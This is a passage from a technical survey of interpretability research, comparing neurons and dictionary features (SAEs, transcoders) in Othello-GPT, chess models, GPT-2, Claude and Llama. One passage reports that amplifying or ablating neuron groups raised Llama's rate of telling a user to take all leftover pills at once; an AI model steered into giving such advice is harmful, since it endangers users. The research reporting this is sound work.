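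Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the 27 percent error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations until such a probe classified one disc as a different colour, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

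Linear probes failed at first because they had the wrong labels, so researchers who knew the board state still had to discover how the model represents it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that later researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then exceeded 99 percent accuracy from the middle layers on. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

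Singh and colleagues also checked for a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that an accurate linear probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did no better than chance, so the board seems to have a single linear representation at that depth.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, used the known board state to test SAEs. They studied Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games. For each model, they trained over 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

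The test needs a list $\mathcal{G}$ of yes-or-no properties of the board. For Othello there are 128, one for each owner of a disc on each of the 64 squares. For chess there are 768, because there are twelve kinds of piece. Features are not yes-or-no, so Karvonen and colleagues count feature $i$ as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

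Coverage measures whether each property has a feature of its own. For every property, it takes the F1 score of the single feature that matches it best, then averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

The reported figure is for the best of ten thresholds $t$. Suppose there are only three properties. The best feature for the first has precision 1.0 and recall 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The best features for the other two have F1s of 0.90 and 0.48. Coverage is then (0.67 + 0.90 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.68.

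Board reconstruction measures whether the features together reveal the whole board. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every property that holds at least 95 percent of the time when the feature is on. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds if any feature with that label is on:

$$P_g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some feature } i \text{ labelled } g, \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

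The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the true board $b(x)$, averaged over test positions:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} F_1\big(P(x);\, b(x)\big).$$

Suppose an Othello position has six discs. If the active features carry labels for five discs and four of those labels are correct, precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 0.73.

The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose one feature is on in half of the positions with an opponent's disc on d3, another is on in the other half, and neither is ever on without that disc. Reconstruction of that square is perfect, but coverage is only 0.67. Coverage is more relevant to circuits, because a circuit that depends on the disc would need both features as nodes.

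### How much of the board the dictionaries captured

The table gives the best scores Karvonen and colleagues report. As a baseline, they trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights.

| Score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
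| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Like the supervised dictionaries for indirect object identification, the linear probe learns from labels and serves as a ceiling. The best SAEs, trained without labels, came close to it on reconstruction but not on coverage. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many chess features respond to a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. When such a feature is active, it reliably indicates the pawn, but it is inactive in most positions with that pawn.

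The Othello coverage score may be too low because of how it is averaged. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reran the test suite and noticed that it divides by 192 properties, including empty squares, but doesn't score the empty squares. The highest possible coverage is therefore 128/192, or 0.67. If the published 0.52 has the same flaw, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78, and the random baseline rises to about 0.4. For chess, an appendix to Karvonen and colleagues' paper lists the best SAE scores for the board as 0.41 and 0.67, while the main results give 0.48 and 0.85. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

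Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic properties of chess positions, for which comparison with the random-weights baseline is essential. For "the player to move has a queen", the best feature scored 0.96, but the best feature from the random network scored 0.93. Queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, so a feature that tracks the move number does nearly as well. For "the player could give check next move", the best feature scored 0.54, against 0.52 for the random network. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, the scores were 0.38 and 0.07, but even the linear probe reached only 0.68. The chess model may not represent forks linearly, which would leave little for the SAE to find.

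Results also vary widely between SAEs. An early test by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), published in *Research Report*, found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The main author called this an n=1 demonstration that SAEs may miss most of the interesting features. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs with similar numbers of active features and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. A weak result from one SAE on Othello is therefore poor evidence about SAEs in general.

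None of these studies reports a coverage score for neurons. The random network controls for what any SAE could extract from the move list, and the linear probe shows what board information can be read linearly from the model's activations. Neither shows whether the model's own MLP neurons match the squares better or worse than the SAE features do.

### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues used their scores to test a new way of training SAEs. The usual penalty is the sum of the feature activations, so one feature with an activation of 4 adds the same penalty as four features with activations of 1. It also pushes every activation below its best value, which is called shrinkage. Researchers want to penalise the number of active features instead, but that number changes in jumps and gives no gradient to train on.

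Their method, p-annealing, replaces the usual penalty with

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s},$$

where the exponent $p_s$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, the single feature with an activation of 4 costs 1.3 and the four features with activations of 1 still cost 4, so the penalty clearly favours fewer features. Starting with a low exponent left training stuck in poor solutions, which is why they lower it gradually. They also adjust $\lambda_s$ at each step so that the overall strength of the penalty does not jump.

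SAEs trained this way had consistently better coverage than standard ones and did about as well as gated SAEs, which need 50 percent more computation per pass. Dictionaries with 8,192 features also matched the board better than those with 4,096, although they looked no better on the usual measures of sparsity and preserved model performance.

### Tracing Othello circuits through features

A dictionary can contain the right variables without showing how the model computes them. To find that computation, He, Ge and colleagues trained a smaller Othello model in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They gave each attention output and MLP output its own dictionary of 1,024 features.

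Their method starts from an output logit, a feature or an attention score and works backwards, splitting each value into contributions from earlier features. For attention, it uses the same sums over features and feature pairs as Ge and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small. The method avoids patching, which can put a model into states it never normally reaches.

MLP layers need an approximation. He and colleagues freeze the factor $\sigma(u)$ in activation functions of the form $u \cdot \sigma(u)$, as RelP later did. If an earlier feature with direction $d_k$ has activation $c_k$, its contribution to a feature of the MLP output is

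$$\mathrm{ADC}(c_k d_k) = w \cdot W_{\mathrm{out}}\big[(W_{\mathrm{in}}\, c_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} x)\big],$$

where $w$ is the encoder's weight vector for the output feature. ADC stands for approximate direct contribution.

If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from feature A and −1 from feature B, it is on, so the frozen factor is 1 and the features get credits of 3 and −1, each multiplied by the neuron's effect on the output feature. If B contributes −4 instead, the neuron is off, the factor is 0, and neither feature gets credit. This is a mistake if the neuron would have suppressed the output feature, because B prevented that suppression by keeping the neuron off. He et al. acknowledge this limitation.

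They compared their method with patching on 180 MLP features. For each feature, they used each method to list the five most important earlier features. The average overlap between the two lists, meaning the number of features on both divided by the number on either, was 0.68. Two lists with four features in common would score 0.67, so the methods mostly agreed. The researchers recommend their method as an efficient alternative to patching and do not claim that it is clearly better.

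The features they found follow a sensible order through the model. Those in the first layer mostly indicate which square a player has just used, those in the middle layers describe the board, and the last MLP layer has features for legal moves. Three case studies show how some of these connect:

- In one game, a white move trapped a black disc. A feature in the second MLP layer registered the change by combining three attention features, one for each of the last three moves along the line. It worked like an AND gate, with the attention heads supplying whose disc was whose.
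- A feature in the next attention layer assembled a local picture of the board from several earlier moves. One head copied information from the same player's earlier move, where "mine" still meant the same thing. Another copied from the opponent's move and turned "mine" into "theirs".
- A head that attends to the opponent's moves did so by matching features and position embeddings that indicated opposite colours at the two positions.

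The second case shows how the model handles ownership labels that reverse every turn, which a list of important heads alone would not have revealed. But He and colleagues chose these examples for their clean structure, and two of the three come from a single game. They also found that the three largest contributors to the board feature explained only a small part of its activation. Most of the other contributors had the same or similar meanings, so a faithful circuit would contain many near-duplicates.

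### Why the features were so dense

The dictionaries that He and colleagues trained were not very sparse. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active features approached 128, the width of the vectors being decomposed. About 75 percent of the features in each dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 256 usable ones, so around half of these were active at once in those layers. Together, the dictionaries had about 1,000 active features at each position. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues typically needed 10 to 20 active features for a layer of 512 neurons.

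He et al. attribute this mainly to the game. A sentence involves few of the things a language model could represent, but every square of an Othello board always has a state, and the description gets longer as the board fills up. They also suspect that they set the sparsity penalty too low, since reconstruction was nearly perfect.

Later work suggests that both explanations are partly right. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs and transcoders on a 6 × 6 Othello model that also had a 128-dimensional residual stream. In the first five layers, the transcoders averaged 10 to 30 active features and the SAEs 23 to 45. In the last layer, the averages rose to 228 for the transcoders and 256 for the SAEs. Better training, a smaller board or both can make the early layers sparse, but a layer that has to score every legal move at once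 may be dense with any dictionary.

### Reading the same model through its neurons

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied the original Othello-GPT without a dictionary. A move is legal if it completes a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own, and they counted 1,036 such patterns on the board. They then checked which of these patterns each MLP neuron responded to.

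Over 60,000 board states, 610 neurons each matched a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh layers, the neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal covered 75 percent of all patterns at that standard. This is a very good fit for units that are supposed to be polysemantic. Each neuron usually covers several patterns, but these are related because they are different reasons for allowing one move.

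Lin and colleagues suspect that the model has no compact algorithm for the game and relies on many local rules that are usually right. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the player to move, and later layers then correct the error.

The neurons had less effect on the output than their F1 scores might suggest. Switching off a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15 percent, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the model spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves, which is what training on random play rewards.

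Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained over 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Replacing such neurons with their trees kept the model's accuracy high, while removing them sharply reduced it.

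Singh and colleagues also tested whether these neurons implement the rules assigned to them. For each square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern applied (the targeted cases) with positions where only the other did (the controls). For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move fell below a tenth of its original probability in 34 percent of the targeted cases and 8 percent of the controls. The effect is specific to the targeted pattern, but in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, and note that a method that examines one neuron at a time could miss computation spread over groups of neurons or attention heads.

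### Features and neurons under similar tests

Zhang applied decision trees to dictionary features and argued that features work better than neurons. In the first layer, the trees matched 58 percent of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99. Zhang wrote that superposition had limited Singh and colleagues' results on neurons to about 80 percent of variance explained.

The two figures are not comparable. F1 measures only whether the tree predicts when a feature is on, while variance explained also depends on how strongly a neuron responds. Zhang's trees could use up to ten tests in a row and draw on about 700 board properties, while those of Singh and colleagues were limited to four tests and 320 properties. The models and board sizes also differed. On Lin and colleagues' more similar measure, hundreds of neurons also scored above 0.99.

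The results also depend on layer depth. The share of transcoder features above 0.99 fell from 58 percent in the first layer of Zhang's model to 2 percent in the last, and the share of SAE features fell from 36 to 7 percent. Rule-based neurons in Othello-GPT were most common in the sixth and seventh of its eight layers, where the model computes legal moves. These results give features no obvious advantage in the late layers, where most of the computation in a legal-move circuit would happen.

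Zhang's interventions show that the features affect the model. When Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18", at one point in a game, the probability of a move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 percent. Changing the model's fifth-layer representation of one square was less simple because it required switching off nine features. All six of Zhang's experiments used the same game, so they show that such interventions can work but not how often they do.

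Zhang's pruning test comes closest to a size comparison. It removed the least active transcoder features for as long as the model's accuracy stayed at about 99.5 percent. The number of features left ranged from 205 in the second layer to 800 in the last. Each MLP layer in this model has 512 neurons, and in two of the six layers more features than that remained. Zhang did not prune the neurons, and many of them might also have been removable. The test also covered play in general, and a circuit for one move could be much smaller, whether it is built from features or neurons.

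Other recent work compares SAE features with probes or raw activations. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* that SAEs give a clearer view of how Othello-GPT builds up compositional features, while linear probes mainly detect whatever helps classification. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from the distance between the model's activations at consecutive moves. The detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68 percent of the time using the residual stream and 75 percent using gated SAE features. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 94 percent.

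### Othello as a stand-in for language

Othello probably makes neurons look better, relative to features, than they would in a language model. SAEs assume that few features are active at once, and a crowded board violates that assumption.

The second concern, which Lin and colleagues raise about their own results, is the size of the model. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for a game with 1,036 legal-move patterns, and a single MLP layer has almost twice as many neurons as there are patterns. A network that large gains little from putting features in superposition, whereas a language model has far more features to represent than neurons. Lin and colleagues suggest training Othello models of different sizes to see whether the neurons become harder to interpret as the network shrinks.

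Nobody in this literature has built a feature circuit and a neuron circuit for the same Othello behaviour and compared their size and faithfulness. Othello suits this comparison because its rules determine which squares matter for each move. A researcher could take a move that is legal only along one diagonal, find the smallest set of neurons and the smallest set of features that preserve its probability, and check both sets against those squares. Singh and colleagues have released a tool that lists the neurons for any such pattern, partly so that others can test whether their own methods find the same structure.

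## Case studies of single behaviours

Language has no equivalent of the Othello board's known variables, so researchers studying feature circuits in language models picked single behaviours, such as completing a year or naming a state capital, and tried to explain each from input to output. The best-known explanations use transcoders instead of SAEs.

### How transcoders differ from autoencoders

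An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how the model computes the next ones. If one SAE decomposes the input of an MLP layer and another decomposes its output, a feature in the first affects a feature in the second through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the effect varies with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later feature in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always have it.

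A transcoder takes the place of the MLP layer. It reads the layer's input $x$ and tries to produce the layer's output from a few active features:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE would have its own input in place of $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and that is the only difference in the loss. But it changes what a circuit can contain. Each transcoder feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly the feature responds, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

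$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation of feature $i$ depends on the input, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.6 and feature $i$ has an activation of 2, it adds 1.2 to the sum that determines whether feature $j$ becomes active. When feature $i$ is inactive, it adds nothing, but the connection of 0.6 can still be computed from the weights.

The same calculation with the model's token embeddings shows which words activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", so Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a feature for mostly Polish surnames without looking at any text.

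Weights can also be misleading, because two features with overlapping directions have a positive dot product even if they are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that this interference often makes raw weights harder to interpret than a graph for a single prompt.

To test how much they could learn from the weights, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from one layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they respond to without reading the text that activates them. One feature took input from semicolon features at the current token and from features for a surname, a year and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the examples confirmed this. In most of these studies they also avoided using first-layer activations on the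 prompt, because those nearly reveal its words.

Transcoders seem to be at least as accurate as SAEs. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, swapping in a transcoder harmed next-token prediction no more than swapping in an SAE with the same number of active features, and sometimes less. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, however, so the SAEs might have done better if theirs had been tuned too.

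### Predicting a later year

When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it assigns higher probability to endings above 37. Earlier researchers had traced much of this behaviour to MLP 10, the eleventh of the model's twelve MLP layers, and examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder on the layer and ran all 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit ending of the first year.

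The features whose activations varied most over these prompts respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. Their strongest connections lead back through one attention head in layer 9 to features for two-digit numbers. Dunefsky and colleagues had not expected the link to two-digit numbers to be so clear in the weights, since only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

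They then compared features with neurons at different circuit sizes by ranking both by how much their activations varied, keeping the top $k$ for every $k$ up to 100, and setting the rest of the layer to zero. The score was the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. This comparison used true neurons, so it avoids the problem with output coordinates.

With fewer than 24 units, features outperformed neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. But adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score. That feature raises the logits of all two-digit years by similar amounts, which doesn't help the model choose a later one. Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the results with this feature removed.

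The result favours features, but by less than it first appears, because every score in the comparison lies between 0.6 and 0.9, including the score with MLP 10 removed entirely. The rest of the model therefore accounts for most of each score, and the choice between features and neurons affects only the remainder.

Several choices may also have made the neurons look worse. Units were ranked by variance, which measures how much a unit's activity changes but not its effect on the output, so an unhelpful feature ranked 24th. On subject-verb agreement, neurons gained more than features when researchers switched to a better ranking method, RelP. Setting units to zero probably also causes more disruption with neurons than with features. Most features are already at zero on any one prompt, and the transcoder's bias can hold the layer's average output, while zeroing about 3,000 neurons removes their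 average contribution. Finally, one bad feature was dropped after the scores were known, but no similar correction was made for the neurons.

### Cross-layer transcoders and their neuron baseline

If a model keeps a concept in the residual stream through ten layers, ten separate transcoders may each learn a feature for it, and a circuit then needs ten nodes for one concept. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, avoid some of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

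$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

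Replacing all the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The original got all of these prompts right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easy cases. But a replacement whose top prediction differs half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer.

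For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error back in and freeze the attention weights and normalisation. This local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They point out that the match doesn't guarantee that both use the same mechanism, so they also perturb features and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects mostly agree.

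The resulting attribution graph has nodes for features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90 percent of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but the remaining graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes in the published diagrams. As with RelP, the attention weights are frozen, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

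The cross-layer design risks hiding steps in a model's computation, which matters for any claim about how many steps the model takes. Suppose feature A in layer 1 activates feature B in layer 2, and B produces the answer. A cross-layer feature for A can learn to write B's contribution directly, so B need not be active. This lowers the sparsity penalty and gives the same output, but the graph shows one step where the model takes two. This happened in a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it.

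As a baseline, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold to zero, varied the threshold, and measured how often the model's top prediction stayed the same. They also marked the threshold above which neurons are about as interpretable as features.

Arora and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison. The simplest test of what the features add would be to trace neurons instead of features with the same method, and they say Anthropic's paper doesn't report such a test. Their objection is sound, because a weakly active neuron can matter a lot to a particular answer and a strongly active one may not matter at all. Tracing selects neurons by their effect on one output, while thresholding removes them throughout the model regardless of their effect.

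Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers could skip training a cross-layer transcoder, run the rest of the method on neurons, and still get useful insights. They train one because it gives simpler and more interpretable circuits. The baseline does not show how much simpler these circuits are than circuits traced through neurons.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of that work, the model first determines that Dallas is in Texas, then gets Austin from "Texas" and "say a capital". Texas is not in the prompt or the answer, so the graph seems to show a reasoning step that the model doesn't write down.

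Arora and colleagues looked for the same circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions of this kind and used RelP, with a zero baseline, to score each neuron's effect on the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that scored at least 0.5 percent of that sum, which left 257 for the Dallas question. They read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups.

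| Group | Neurons | Notes on what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One is specific to English, one multilingual, one tied to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One responds to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One responds mainly to Houston, the other to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | No further detail |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | One is linked to words ending in "un" |

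The groups match the categories in Anthropic's graph. Arora and colleagues tested them by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

In a milder test on all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues scaled the top neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. Its consistent, readable role across a whole dataset is good evidence against the view that neurons are too mixed to be useful circuit units.

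The match between the two circuits is weaker evidence. Arora and colleagues already knew which categories Anthropic had found when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and other choices might have led to a different diagram. The labels are also imprecise, since neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one that responds to places across Texas could just as well belong to the "Texas" group. This matters because the separation between those two groups is the main evidence that the model takes two steps.

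They also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. These neurons appeared on every dataset and at many token positions, and they seem to be always active, so their activity isn't specific to state capitals. That is a good reason to leave them out of a diagram, but not out of a count of what the model needs for the answer.

The sizes of the two circuits can't be compared because one comes from Claude and the other from Llama. Steering shows that the 23 neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't test faithfulness, which is whether they would still produce the answer if everything else were ablated.

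### Grouping neurons automatically

The same team later tried to remove the hand selection. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that automatically traces a neuron circuit, sorts the neurons into groups and labels the groups. For each neuron and prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits.

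Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. With $s_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{out}}$ for the cosine similarities of the two lists, and negative values set to zero, the similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2\, s_{\mathrm{in}}\, s_{\mathrm{out}}}{s_{\mathrm{in}} + s_{\mathrm{out}}} .$$

If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (input similarity 0.9) but affect the output differently (output similarity 0.1), the ordinary average of the two similarities is 0.5, while the harmonic mean, which the pipeline uses, is 0.18. The lower score keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it. The pipeline averages the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear, then applies a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers still choose the number of groups.

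Language models write the labels, and the pipeline scores each label by how well another model can use it to predict the numbers in the lists. On the hand-picked groups from the Dallas circuit, an expert's labels and the automatic ones scored about equally well on inputs, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. On outputs, the automatic labels averaged 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, each automatic label was the best of 20 candidates by the same score, which gave the automatic labels a considerable advantage.

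The pipeline recovered much of the earlier account with 64 groups for the whole set of capital questions. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made it answer "Texas" instead, at 93.4 percent. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing most other groups had little effect.

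Arora and colleagues regard this as a match with their earlier results. The last step does match, but here one group covers both Dallas and Texas, which the hand-sorted circuit had kept apart. The neurons therefore give clearer evidence of a step from the state to its capital than of a separate step from the city to the state.

ADAG was also tested on a behaviour that nobody had already mapped, so no earlier diagram could have guided how it grouped the neurons. One prompt sometimes gets Llama to tell a user to take all of their leftover pills at once. Using about 150 variants of the prompt, the pipeline sorted the relevant neurons into 20 groups. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent. Doubling the activations of another group of 23, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised the share to 90 percent,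 and switching that group off lowered it to 12 percent. Some of this effect is damage to the model, since incoherent answers rose from 5 to 21 percent when the first group was switched off and to 13 percent when the second was doubled.

### Both units in the same model

ADAG's experiments used only neurons, but its code made a direct comparison easy. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced how Gemma-2-2B answered 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They built one set of graphs from public single-layer transcoders and another from the model's MLP neurons. GPT-5 mini then described each unit from text that activates it and sorted the descriptions into groups.

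The groups of transcoder features included the right state or country on 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing the group for that state or country made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely, including on questions the model originally got wrong.

The table shows how many units the language model was able to place in a group.

| Unit | Units per graph | Placed in a group | Share |
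|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2 percent |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6 percent |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. In their graph for Burlington, the features include a Vermont group that the neurons lack. In their graph for Wilmington, the features include groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that are also missing from the neurons.

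This is the fairest comparison of the two units on this task, and it favours features, but the gap in the shares overstates the difference. Patel and colleagues kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the number placed in groups would be similar. The neuron graphs therefore reach much further down the ranking, where units of either kind are less likely to be relevant to the question. They also instructed GPT-5 mini to leave out grammatical and irrelevant units, so an ungrouped neuron may still have a clear meaning. The comparison measures how well a language model can sort descriptions and gives no faithfulness score for either graph.

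### Two explanations that failed

Researchers rarely write up failed case studies, but they did for two that used SAE features. In one, the researchers tried to explain complete forward passes of GPT-2 small using the kind of feature circuit that Marks and colleagues had introduced. They looked first at the most important feature just before each prediction, reasoning that if this last step made no sense, nothing further back could explain the output.

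| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82 percent) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81 percent) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95 percent) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6 percent) | "question" |
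| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9 percent) | Computer code |

Only the parenthesis and "question" features were judged to predict the next token correctly. Even for those two, the circuit stopped making sense one step earlier, where the strongest contributors to each were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The features were often relevant to the text, but the connections between them did not explain the output.

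The researchers concluded that SAE features describe each layer too locally to be chained together, and that cross-layer methods are needed. They didn't build a cross-layer circuit, so their results don't test whether such methods are needed. The sample was also small, at five prompts with one top feature each. Their standard was strict too, since a feature for the surnames of famous Michaels is surely part of why the model predicts "Jordan".

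The other failure was on a much simpler task, naming the first letter of a word. The prompt gives examples such as "Tartan has the first letter: T" and ends with a word that starts with "E". Researchers chose the task because of feature absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a general one on some inputs. They used a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream after an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, and scored each feature by its effect on the logit of "E" relative to the average of the other letters.

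Over 5,000 prompts, two features had average scores about ten times higher than any other. On about 20 percent of the prompts, however, a different feature was the most important. A small circuit chosen by average score would keep only the top two and ablate the rest, so it would leave out the most important feature on those prompts.

The missing features pointed in largely different directions from the main two. Only 6 percent of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either one, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. This threshold is very low, since random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would exceed it about 22 percent of the time. So the model, or at least the dictionary's version of it, detects the same letter through unrelated directions for different words. The researchers could not tell whether the missing features were backups or a form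 of absorption.

The two studies show that feature circuits can fail on easy behaviours. Neither tested neurons on the same prompts, so they don't show that neurons would have done better.

### What a chosen example can establish

A successful case study shows that some units in a model have a specific effect on one behaviour. Steering the units makes this a causal claim, which holds regardless of how the researchers found them. For example, the neuron that switches Llama's answers from capitals to states has that effect whether or not researchers picked it by hand.

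Published examples can be highly selected, which matters when people use them to draw conclusions about a type of unit. Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate the graphs for interest, then reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model under study continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text mentions no water. Readers can't estimate from these two graphs how often features give a clear account, though most of the other 998 may be accurate but dull.

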